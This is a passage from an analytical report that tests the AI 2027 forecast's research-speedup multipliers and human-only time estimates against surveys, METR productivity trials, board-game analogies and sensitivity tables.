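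AI 2027 calls this argument "highly speculative", and its authors say they are confident only that the top of the distribution is probably not exactly where the best person is. They also say they put little effort into estimating where the multiplier would level off. In the scenario it reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, but they think the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000.

### How far the human evidence reaches

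The modest version of the authors' claim, that an AI could be a better machine learning researcher than the best human, is convincing. Human evolution didn't select for skill at machine learning experiments, so there is no good reason to think it produced the best possible researcher. But a SIAR needs 10 times the taste of the best human, and that is much harder to justify.

The survey doesn't help much in showing whether the trend is levelling off, because its 3.25x compares only two points, the median researcher and the best. The authors would need at least one more point, such as the taste of a researcher at the 90th percentile. If most of the 3.25x came between the median and the 90th percentile, the curve would already be flattening at the top.

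Salaries are also an unreliable guide. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains how small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in pay when one person's work serves a large market. If a company spends billions on compute, a researcher who improves the results by 5% is worth an enormous salary. Companies may also pay for knowledge of a competitor's methods, or to stop a competitor from hiring the same person.

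The limit that Lindy's law gives depends heavily on where the known range starts. The company's best researcher is 3.25 times as good as its median researcher, so starting from that median would put the limit another 3.25x above the best. If the range starts from the median AI researcher worldwide, using the authors' ratio of at least 3 between the two medians, it is about 10x, and the limit would be another 10x above the best. If it starts from the average person, who can't do AI research, it has no clear size. The limit also depends on using a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, going from 1 to 3.25 is a gain of 2.25, and gaining another 2.25 would make a researcher only 1.7 times as good as the best.

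#### How good is the best researcher on a million Earths?

The guess about a million Earths is easier to test because it follows from the shape of the distribution. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) discusses how far above humans AIs might get after they automate AI research. In it, Greenblatt puts the best person in a profession of two million about five standard deviations above the median. He guesses that the few best researchers at an AI company are about three standard deviations above its median employee.

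If taste is lognormal and three standard deviations make a researcher 3.25 times better, then each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.48. Searching a thousand Earths instead of one would find someone about 1.2 standard deviations above our best researcher, or 1.6x better. Searching a million would find someone 2.2 standard deviations above, or 2.4x better, which is well short of the authors' 10x. A SIAR would be about six standard deviations above the best human, and finding such a person would take more than a billion billion Earths. Greenblatt thinks human variation stops before that point, at roughly seven to nine standard deviations above the median.

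A power law gives a very different answer. If the best of 500 researchers is 3.25 times as good as the median and the tail follows a power law, the best of a thousand Earths is about 4 times better than our best, and the best of a million is about 19 times better. The authors' 10x is between the two. Their argument about extra Earths therefore seems to depend on a power law, but their model elsewhere in the forecast assumes a lognormal distribution. If Joo, Aguinis and Bradley are right that exponential tails are more common than either, the extra Earths would help even less.

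This means the human distribution supports the 250x less than the authors suggest. Under a lognormal distribution, a SIAR is far beyond anything people could demonstrate, so the 250x depends on AIs following the same trend in a range where there are no people to observe. The 250x could still be right, because a SIAR isn't a human and its abilities don't have to be possible for one.

Greenblatt is cautious about this too. He thinks the best researchers at AI companies are much better than the median, so returns to greater ability probably don't diminish immediately. But the extrapolation extends six standard deviations beyond the best human, which is farther than the range the trend is based on. He finds it plausible that diminishing returns become severe just beyond the human range, even if there is no sign of them within it.

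### Chess, checkers and Go

Board games are among the few activities where AIs are already far better than the best humans, so they offer a way to check whether differences in skill between humans predict how far AIs can surpass the best of them.

The extrapolation method does fairly well when applied to chess. A typical grandmaster is rated about 2,500, and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, reached 2,882. Ratings are already logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by 10, so the gaps can be added directly. Adding two more gaps of the same size to Carlsen's rating gives about 3,650, and the strongest chess engines are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists. These lists are only loosely comparable with human ratings, because engines now play almost entirely against each other, but the engines are clearly far above any person.

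Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Carlsen would never be as good as the top chess engines, even if he studied chess for billions of years. More effort can't always make up for a less capable mind, and the same may be true in research. Greenblatt goes further with Go, where he thinks the best AI that developers could now train would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths.

Checkers (draughts) is a counterexample. Marion Tinsley was far ahead of other champions but already close to perfect, so his lead didn't mean there was plenty of room above him, as an argument like Lindy's law would suggest. He dominated the game for about four decades and lost fewer than ten games in that time. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. However intelligent an AI is, it can't do better than a draw against a player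 who makes no mistakes, and Tinsley made very few.

Research is probably more like chess than checkers, since it is much more complicated than either game and people are unlikely to be near perfect at it. But how far engines surpass people at chess depends on the measure. Ratings are based on who wins, and a player who chooses slightly better moves throughout a game will win most of the time. In most positions, a top grandmaster plays a move about as good as the engine's. If players were scored by how many good moves they made, engines would look only a little better than Carlsen. AI research has no opponent, and the multiplier measures how much progress a company makes, so a small but consistent advantage in judgment may count for less than it does in chess.

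Games also provide feedback quickly and with little compute, so an AI can play millions of them against itself and learn from each result. A research AI has to learn its taste from experiments, which take more compute and time. Newman notes on Second Thoughts that some people accept that computers are far better than humans at chess but doubt that they could be better by as much at messier tasks, such as forecasting or persuasion. Choosing experiments is partly forecasting, because the researcher has to predict which ones will be worth running. If some results are close to unpredictable, even a perfect forecaster would have to run those experiments to learn the results.

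### From better taste to faster research

The last step is to convert the SIAR's skill into a research speedup. AI 2027 measures that skill by the value of the SIAR's labour, and because of compute bottlenecks, a tenfold increase in that value might speed up research by much less than 10x.

The survey question mostly avoids this problem because it asked about progress at a company with a fixed compute budget, so the 3.25x already includes the bottlenecks of a company with human staff. Applying the 3.25x again for each further gap in skill is valid if every gap has the same proportional effect on progress. It overestimates the speedup if compute shortages become more severe as research speeds up, which would happen if labour and compute are complements.

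Taste may be an exception to this because, as Lifland told AXRP, research taste that is 5 times better gets 5 times as much value from the same experiment compute. The authors define taste this way, so it converts directly into speed. The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone could have 10 or 80 times the taste of the best human, and Lifland accepts that there is a limit somewhere. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the forecast, keeps the two-gap definitions of SIAR and ASI but has AI progress level off as it approaches the limits of intelligence.

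With compute fixed, a multiplier also measures how much more a company learns from each hour of chip time. At 250x, the company would make as much progress in a week as it would in nearly five years with the same chips but no AI. At 2,000x, a week would match 38 years.

Avoiding bad experiments is unlikely to achieve this on its own. Suppose 1 in 20 of a company's experiments leads to a useful improvement and the company learns nothing from the rest. A researcher who always knew which experiments to run would make the company 20 times faster. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers also learn from failed experiments. Any further speedup would have to come from better experiments than the company would otherwise have thought of, or from learning more from each one. To get 80x from taste after a SAR has already made the best human choices, an AI would have to find research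 directions that people had missed entirely.

On Second Thoughts, Newman gives an example of how ASI could reach a speedup of 2,500x, his figure for it in the scenario. The AIs could choose experiments that are 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less compute for each one. He thinks any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. Choosing better experiments and learning more from them, which depend on taste, together contribute 50x, and the other 50x comes from avoiding bugs and using less compute. The AI 2027 authors attribute 80x to taste above the best human level and the remaining 25x to the SAR's multiplier, which already includes having researchers as good as the best humans.

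The time each experiment takes could be an even tighter limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that without better experiment selection, research would run into sharply diminishing returns because of hardware and latency (the delay before a result arrives). Better selection reduces the number of experiments, but some questions may be answerable only with a long training run. If a run takes a week, a company with a multiplier of 2,000 would have to make 38 years' worth of progress while waiting for the result.

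## Can researchers judge research speedups?

The 25x, 250x and 2,000x multipliers depend heavily on what researchers said in the survey of eight, Forethought's five interviews and the polls about compute. Their answers are good evidence only if the researchers are fairly typical, can judge situations nobody has experienced, and meant research progress rather than labour speedup. There are reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

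### Small samples of friends and contacts

Even a random sample of five people can't show precisely what a larger group thinks. Each person has a 50% chance of being above the group's median, so the chance that all five are on the same side of it is about 6%. This gives about 94% confidence that the median is between the lowest and highest answers. In Forethought's interviews, that was a wide range, from 1.5x to 20x. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the interview average a 90% interval of 1.25x to 20x, which is about right for a sample of this size.

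It leaves little room for bias, though. Forethought's interviewers and those who ran the survey of eight both asked people they already knew, and friends of people who expect a fast takeoff may be more likely to expect one themselves.

A better sample is hard to get. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers for interviews, and only 25 agreed. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. Researchers at frontier companies said that seeing progress from the inside had convinced them it was fast. They also said that people who already believed in fast progress were more likely to leave academia for those companies. More sceptical participants said the companies had a financial reason to exaggerate. Frontier researchers may therefore know the most about the subject and still be unrepresentative.

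Lifland would give researchers at frontier companies by far the most weight. He expects others to report higher speedups from AI, because their work usually needs less compute and often starts from scratch. But the academics are also more sceptical about explosive growth. Outsiders might therefore overestimate how much AI speeds up research at frontier companies now and underestimate how much it could do so later, so no simple correction would work for both estimates.

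### The late-2024 survey and the meaning of "speedup"

While preparing AI 2027, the authors asked a few researchers how much AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress at their companies. Lifland later described this as a late-2024 survey of four frontier researchers, who put the speedup at about 1.1x to 1.2x. However, he listed five answers: 1.05x to 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. Most were from November 2024, and the lowest came from a former frontier researcher in early 2025.

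Lifland thought these estimates were too high. He thought researchers tend to underestimate how much of a labour speedup is lost when it is converted into progress, especially when they fill in a form without discussing it. Judging from their other answers, he thought at least two people had not understood the difference. The AI 2027 website gave 1.05x for December 2024, although that figure was relative to 2023's AI systems and the survey's estimates were relative to 2022's. Lifland couldn't remember exactly how the authors had chosen the 1.05x, but guessed that they had estimated it mostly independently and checked it against the survey.

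This confusion may also have affected the 6.25x and 3.25x behind the larger multipliers. The question about current speedups was an optional one on a form about differences in ability between researchers, and the dates match those of the survey of eight, so the same people very probably supplied those figures. Anyone who confused labour with progress in one answer could have done so in the others. The authors used medians, which limits the effect of two bad answers, but two answers can still noticeably shift a median of eight. The 3.25x is less vulnerable than the 6.25x because it covers only research taste, which improves progress directly through better experiments.

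Mistaking a labour speedup for a research speedup also causes a larger error when the speedup is large. Kwa (2026), in a note giving his own opinion rather than that of his colleagues at METR, uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which, with compute fixed, the research speedup is the labour speedup raised to the power of 0.55. A labour speedup of 1.3x then gives a research speedup of about 1.16x, so the mistake produces an estimate about 12% too high. A labour speedup of 30x gives a research speedup of 6.5x, so the estimate is almost five times too high.

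### METR's randomized trial

There is one good test of whether people can tell how much AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, which took about two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the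 result, and offered them money for accurate predictions.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

The developers took longer when they could use AI, but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they weren't bad at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

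Their estimate afterwards was about 1.5 times the measured speed. We can't use that factor to correct the forecast, because nothing in the trial suggests that people overestimate every speedup by the same factor. Even if they did, dividing the 25x by 1.5 would give about 17x, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. The trial does show that people can get even the direction of an effect wrong just after experiencing it many times.

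Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from the slowdown itself. The developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects averaged more than a million lines, both of which probably made AI less useful. The trial also measured labour on short coding tasks outside AI companies, so it offers only indirect evidence about the pace of AI research.

### Developers who won't work without AI

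METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. By February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that more of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

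The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI could speed up most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some developers off. Some participants used several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

In the raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

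Surveys have a similar problem because fewer and fewer people can clearly remember research without AI, the baseline for a progress multiplier. Lifland chose a recent baseline for the late-2024 survey partly because he thought people would find it easier to compare the present with the recent past. As AI takes over more of the work, researchers will increasingly have to imagine both sides of the comparison.

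### Gains in speed and gains in value

People can also report a large speedup quite accurately without producing much more of value. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour.

With AI, the engineer's old day's work of four documents and 0.8 of a code change takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.67x. The engineer now completes four documents and four code changes a day, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speedup of 3x on the new work. METR measures the value of each day as the square root of documents times code changes, which makes the new day 2.24 times as valuable as the old one.

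All three numbers measure the same change. METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value falls between the other two if people divide their time sensibly. The numbers can differ greatly when people use AI for things they would never have bothered to do by hand, such as making an attractive website that adds little to a research project.

The progress multiplier is closest to the value measure, since it is based on how long the same progress would take without AI. Forethought's question about years of AI progress was also close to the value measure, while its question about a past project measured the speedup on old tasks. Poll respondents were asked how much faster research would go, which some may have taken to mean how much faster they would finish tasks.

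#### What 349 workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about gains in both speed and value, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. Their median estimate for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of those three questions should have had almost the same answer but didn't, which suggests that wording alone can change the result noticeably.

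If the gain in the value of someone's work measures their labour speedup, Greenblatt's exponent converts the reported gains of 1.4x to 2x into research speedups of about 1.2x to 1.5x. A company's staff could therefore correctly report working three times as fast while its research goes at most 1.5 times as fast.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions about value. Two of them had public work done with AI that METR could see, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more, and thought a fifth had probably become much faster without producing 10 times the value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

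This sample was much larger than the authors' but was not random. Many participants came from METR's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed cold or from directories responded.

Self-reports from inside an AI company also seem high. Kwa notes that Anthropic's staff reported a median output gain of 4x in March 2026. A month later, Anthropic said AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was well short of a doubling. Kwa thinks the figures differ mainly because they measure different things, but Greenblatt's formula converts a 4x output gain into 2.1x faster progress, still more than a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains or the formula overstates how much those gains speed up progress.

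### From present tools to imagined ones

These studies can't test the multipliers directly. In the 2025 trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Most of that lost time would disappear with a superhuman coder (SC), so the slowdown is not evidence against the 5x multiplier for an SC. A large speedup from today's coding agents wouldn't confirm the 25x multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) either, because an SAR also chooses the experiments and would create far more demand for compute.

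The trial's evidence about people's judgment may still apply to forecasts of AI research speedups. The developers were estimating an effect on their own work, using tasks they had just finished. Someone imagining a company with 30 fast copies of every employee has no similar experience to rely on, so larger errors seem likely. Those errors could be underestimates, though, because people may exaggerate how much a tool helps them now and still fail to imagine what a much better one could do.

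*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives some evidence of this second mistake. Owen interviewed eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits for Epoch AI. They all expected engineering tasks such as coding and debugging to drive the automation of AI research over the next five years, but they disagreed widely about how fast. Two expected AI to carry out experiments from a description in ordinary language, while another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Six doubted that AI would soon be able to implement a specified change to a model or fix a difficult bug by itself.

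Less than two years later, METR wrote that coding agents could complete some software projects that take people days or weeks. The median worker in its 2026 survey also claimed a gain in value of at least 40%. That figure is a self-report, but most of Owen's researchers seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at engineering, though most had stressed that they weren't confident in their predictions.

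People have to imagine more for some inputs to AI 2027 than for others. Researchers know their colleagues and have some basis for comparing the best with the median, though nobody has seen a company made up entirely of either. Some have also had to work with much less compute than they were used to. Forethought's scenario is further from anyone's experience, and no survey has asked about a researcher ten times better than the best human, because respondents would have no way to judge what that meant.

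### Larger and more structured studies

More careful questions help with some of these problems. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. They asked participants for the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR specified how a panel of experts would decide whether this threefold acceleration had happened.

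The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. With compute growing as usual, a threefold acceleration requires software progress to be five times faster. This equals the superhuman coder's multiplier, although the pilot's threshold is harder to meet because the pace must last two years despite diminishing returns.

The low probabilities could reflect doubt that AI would be good enough by then, rather than an expectation that it would have little effect. The organizers therefore asked again, this time supposing that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts in the pilot thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, a condition much closer to a SAR. Some superforecasters remained much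 more sceptical.

The pilot gives the authors some support, since most of the experts expected a large acceleration once AI could do the whole job, but it can't distinguish a multiplier of 10 from one of 100. Its sample was about as small as the authors' samples, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Although METR defined acceleration carefully, some participants seem to have interpreted it differently. The forecasts also weren't fully independent of earlier interviews, since one participant cited Owen's as evidence.

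Field and colleagues had the largest set of interviews, with 25, but didn't ask for a multiplier and don't claim to have found a consensus. Their interviews are more useful for understanding the reasons behind people's expectations. In 11 of them, researchers raised compute as a possible limit. Fifteen people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, often expecting AI to find the ideas harder. This fits the AI 2027 authors' decision to treat coding and research taste as separate milestones.

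### When a single number is justified

The authors don't claim that their informal data are strong. Lifland agreed with a critic that the takeoff forecast relied on guesswork, but argued that a forecast has to use guesses when good data don't exist. No company has yet had a SAR, so there is no series of past multipliers to extrapolate. Lifland also thought the team's guesses deserved some weight because few people had spent as long on these questions. The critic replied that spending time on a guess doesn't make it more reliable.

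The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* makes a similar case for modelling, arguing that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a good reason to write down assumptions and ask other people about them. For example, the survey of eight gave a larger gap between researchers than the authors had guessed, and they changed their estimate.

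Informal data can be better than nothing but still too weak to support a single number. The authors are wary of surveys elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. It adds that most experts seem not to have thought deeply about such forecasts, and concludes that the team should make its own. The researchers asked about speedups were at least answering questions closer to their own work, but small changes in wording could have affected their answers too.

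A point estimate from a survey is reasonable when many people describe something they have experienced and someone has checked similar answers against measurements. Estimates of current speedups may eventually meet that standard. An unreliable point estimate can still be useful, for example in a story that needs a definite pace. Lifland told AXRP that specific hypotheses have value even when each is unlikely to be right.

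The answers support only a range of speedups for a SAR. The authors' 90% intervals for Methods 2 and 3 are wide enough to be believable, but their simulation uses 25x in every run.

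## How far the forecast depends on the multipliers

At the median, unaided researchers would need 4 years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), another 19 to reach a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and another 95 to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), for a total of 118 years. With the four multipliers, the same work takes about ten months, an average speedup of about 138 times.

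Because the simulation uses the same four multipliers on every run, the published date ranges don't show what would happen if those numbers were wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% intervals are May 2027 to 2034 for the SIAR and June 2027 to after 2100 for ASI, and their width comes entirely from variation in the human-only times.

### Changing the multipliers

The figures in the table were calculated for this report. They use the median human-only times and let the multiplier rise exponentially between milestones, as the simulation does. The SAR multipliers of 5x and 112x are the ends of Method 3's 90% interval. In those two rows, the SIAR's multiplier stays at 10 times the SAR's, and the ASI's stays at 80 times the SAR's.

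| Multipliers | SC to SAR (years) | SAR to SIAR (years) | SIAR to ASI (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| SC at 2x | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| SC at 10x | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| SAR at 5x, later ones scaled down | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 3.1 |
| SAR at 112x, later ones scaled up | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| No increase above 25x | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

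The totals are useful for comparison but aren't forecasts, since adding up medians gives less than the published overall median of 13 months.

The forecast depends little on the SC's 5x multiplier. Cutting it to 2x adds four months, and even if the SC didn't speed up research, the total would be 1.65 years. This is because the first step needs only 4 years of human work, and the multiplier rises towards 25 while that work is being done.

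This result depends on the multiplier rising gradually between milestones. If it stayed at each milestone's value until the company reached the next one, the total would be 1.9 years with the published multipliers and 3.1 years with an SC multiplier of 2x. Some gradual rise is realistic, because a company can use its AI researchers before they qualify as SARs. But the forecast gives no argument for the path it assumes. The AI Futures Project later found that its separate timelines forecast had overestimated how much AIs developed between 2025 and the SC would speed up research, partly because of a bug and partly because of an optimistic interpolation method.

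The SAR's 25x multiplier matters most, because AI 2027 calculates the 250x and 2,000x as multiples of it. An error in it therefore changes the length of every step. Their total length changes almost ninefold between the two ends of Method 3's interval.

Without any speedup from AIs that are better researchers than the best humans, takeoff would last about five years, nearly four of them in the last step. The exact size of that speedup matters less. If the median-to-best gap were 2x instead of 3.25x, the SIAR's multiplier would be 100 and ASI's about 350, but takeoff would still last only 1.35 years.

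The slower rows probably exaggerate the delay because they hold computing power fixed, as the forecast does, and that is much less realistic over five years than over ten months. The model that replaced the forecast in December 2025 lets computing power grow. The AI Futures Project says this is why the new model assigns less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

### Where the multiplier levels off

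Kokotajlo and Lifland tell people who doubt such high multipliers that the story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. They also suggest reading the scenario's eventual 1,000,000x loosely, to mean that AIs speed up some fields of research by 1,000x and make discoveries in others that unaided humans never could.

The next table tests their reply by letting the multiplier rise as before until it reaches a limit, then holding it there.

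| Highest multiplier | Time from SC to ASI |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (as published) | 0.85 years |
| 1,000 | 0.86 years |
| 250 | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 1.7 years |
| 50 | 2.7 years |
| 25 | 5.0 years |

Limiting the multiplier to 1,000 delays ASI by only about three days, because the multiplier doesn't pass 1,000 until two thirds of the last step is complete. The remaining third, about 32 years of human work, then takes about 12 days instead of about 8. The authors' reply is right, and they could have made a stronger claim, since even a limit of 250 would delay ASI by only about 11 weeks.

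However, the reply doesn't rebut someone who expects the multiplier to level off between 25 and 100. In that range, takeoff takes years, and the events in the scenario would probably change. Lifland told AXRP that in the scenario, China is only a few months behind the leading American company when that company has to decide whether to slow down. A few months' lead matters much more if ASI is less than a year away than if it is five years away.

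The low limits are also the hardest to rule out, because any multiplier above 25x depends on AIs having much better research taste than any human.

### How the authors got the human-only times

The multipliers are half of the calculation, and the human-only times are the other half. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. Kokotajlo supplied ideas for some of the times, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from those to the later milestones.

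For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the first SC might lack. Besides the 15% chance that it would already be a SAR, they saw a 25% chance that it would need new training environments that take no more compute than the SC's did, which they thought people could build in about 2 years. There was a 30% chance that the necessary training would take much more compute, so researchers would first have to make their algorithms more efficient. In the remaining 30%, researchers would need a scientific advance, such as a way for AIs to learn from less data. They guessed that each of the last two cases would take about 5 years, with a range of 2 to 15.

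As evidence that such advances take years and not decades, AI 2027 cites game-playing AI, which it says went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero in about a decade. It actually took about six years. AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player in 2015, and EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play, appeared in 2021. But researchers had more and more compute during those years, while the forecast's hypothetical human researchers have a fixed supply.

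#### From 5 years to 19 and 95

The 19 years from SAR to SIAR come from an assumption that research has diminishing returns, with each doubling of cumulative research effort improving AIs by the same proportion. The authors estimate that humanity will have done about 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time an AI matches the company's median researcher. They guess that people would need another 5 years to reach a SAR, which matches the company's best researcher. That would bring the total to 15 years, or 1.5 times as much.

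A SIAR is two more such gaps above the SAR, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to 33.75 years. That is 18.75 years more than at the SAR.

The formula magnifies errors in the 5-year guess for the first gap, for which the authors give an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. If the first gap is 1 year, the formula gives 2.3 years from SAR to SIAR. If it is 25 years, the formula gives 394, close to the published upper end of 380. A 25-fold range in the guess therefore becomes a range of about 165-fold in the result.

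For the last step, the authors apply a similar formula to an uncertain number of jumps, each the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. Their median is 1.5 jumps, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. The published interval for this step reaches a million years because a slow first gap can coincide with many jumps. The authors think the upper end is probably too high, but note that progress could conceivably slow this much if compute never grew.

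#### Which uncertainty is larger

Doubling the guess about human time from 5 years to 10 would make the last two steps take more than four times as long in calendar time. Halving the 25x multiplier, along with the multipliers based on it, would make them take only twice as long. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to the guess about human time, which no survey supports.

The intervals support the same conclusion. With the published multipliers, the step from SAR to SIAR takes between 0.04 and 5.9 years across the 80% interval for human-only time, a roughly 150-fold range. (Kokotajlo and Lifland give the upper end as 56 years. This must be a mistake, since it would put the upper end for the SIAR in the 2080s, while their table has 2034.) The SAR's multiplier varies only 22-fold across Method 3's 90% interval, which should be wider than an 80% interval.

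Including uncertainty about the 25x would not change the published range much, but only because the human-only time is so uncertain. If the two uncertainties are independent, a rough calculation gives 0.03 to 7.5 years for this step, instead of 0.04 to 5.9. The calculation also assumes that a SIAR would be 10 times as useful as a SAR. If that is wrong, the last step would be affected most.

Newman's more general criticism, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, was that the forecast's guesses mostly depend on earlier ones, so people should have much less confidence in the final result than in any single step. This applies to both inputs, since the 19 and 95 years build on the guess of 5 years, and the 250x and 2,000x build on the 25x.

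### Do the two inputs share assumptions?

The survey of eight researchers doesn't directly affect the 19 years. The formula uses the time people need to cross one median-to-best gap, so the size of the gap doesn't matter. But the authors use the survey to check whether their assumption about diminishing returns is reasonable. They take the gap to be about 5x, or 2.3 doublings in the value of research labour. Going from 10 years of effort to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4, meaning each doubling of effort doubles the value of AI labour four times.

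AI 2027 compares its estimate of r with Tom Davidson's, which was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. It calls its own figure high but "not wildly off", and argues that Davidson gives too little weight to new abilities that older algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. Still, the difference has a large effect. With a 5x gap, the step from SAR to SIAR would take 60 years of human work instead of 19 if r were 2, and about 200 if r were 1.2. At the published multipliers, those correspond to 0.9 and 3.2 calendar years, respectively.

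The 5x in this check also doesn't match the rest of the forecast, which uses 6.25x for all skills and 3.25x for research taste alone. With 3.25x, r would be 2.9, closer to Davidson's first estimate. The AI Futures Project later described r as "crudely estimated" and gave its value in the old forecast as 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another.

The SC's multiplier also affects the human-only times. AI 2027 predicts that an AI matching the median researcher will arrive up to three months before the SC, and it converts those three months into three years of human work because an SC makes research five times faster. But three months at 5x is 15 months, not three years. The error has little effect; if correcting it reduced the 5-year guess to 4.6 years, the 19 years would become about 16.5.

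The definition of a SIAR connects the two inputs more closely. If the gap between the median and best researchers is larger than the survey's estimate, a SIAR would speed up research more but would also be harder to build. If r is 4, a 2x gap would mean 6 years of human work and a multiplier of 100, and the step would last 7 weeks. A 6.25x gap would mean about 23 years of human work and a multiplier of 977, and the step would last more than 12 weeks. The larger gap makes the step slower even though the multiplier is almost ten times as high. Raising the multiplier while keeping 19 years of human work would make the step faster, so anyone who revises the survey's gap should revise both inputs.

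#### Shorter human times and lower multipliers

Errors in the two inputs could also offset each other. Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. Overall, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted, seem to have had a similar view. Three of them estimated how long the step from SAR to SIAR would take, assuming a SAR arrived in 2027. Their combined median for human-only time was 11.5 years, lower than the authors' 19, but they expected the step to take one year of calendar time, compared with the authors' 0.3.

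Dividing 11.5 by 1 suggests an average speedup of about 11x during this step, while the authors' figures imply 64x. If the SIAR is still 10 times as useful as the SAR, the forecasters' medians correspond to a SAR multiplier of about 4.5, slightly below the bottom of Method 3's interval. This comparison is rough because it divides one group median by another and the forecasters may have allowed for delays that the simulation leaves out. But it shows that someone can accept the authors' method, expect less human work than the authors do, and still forecast a takeoff several times slower because they expect much smaller speedups.

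The authors' later revision mainly affected the forecast's other input, the human-only times. The December 2025 model has a slower median takeoff, although it still gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast as the old median. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AIs improve at research taste, a question the old forecast had answered through the human-only times. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from an automated coder, a less demanding milestone than the SC, to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of ten years or a little more.

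## Calculating the multiplier from a model, and what has been measured

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the four multipliers in the 2025 forecast themselves. The AI Futures Model, which replaced the forecast in December 2025, calculates the multiplier by simulation. The AI Futures Project now calls the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift".

The authors write that only some of the new model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are still intuitive guesses. But each guess is about something narrower than how much faster research would go, so it is easier to see which guesses matter.

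### From experiments to software progress

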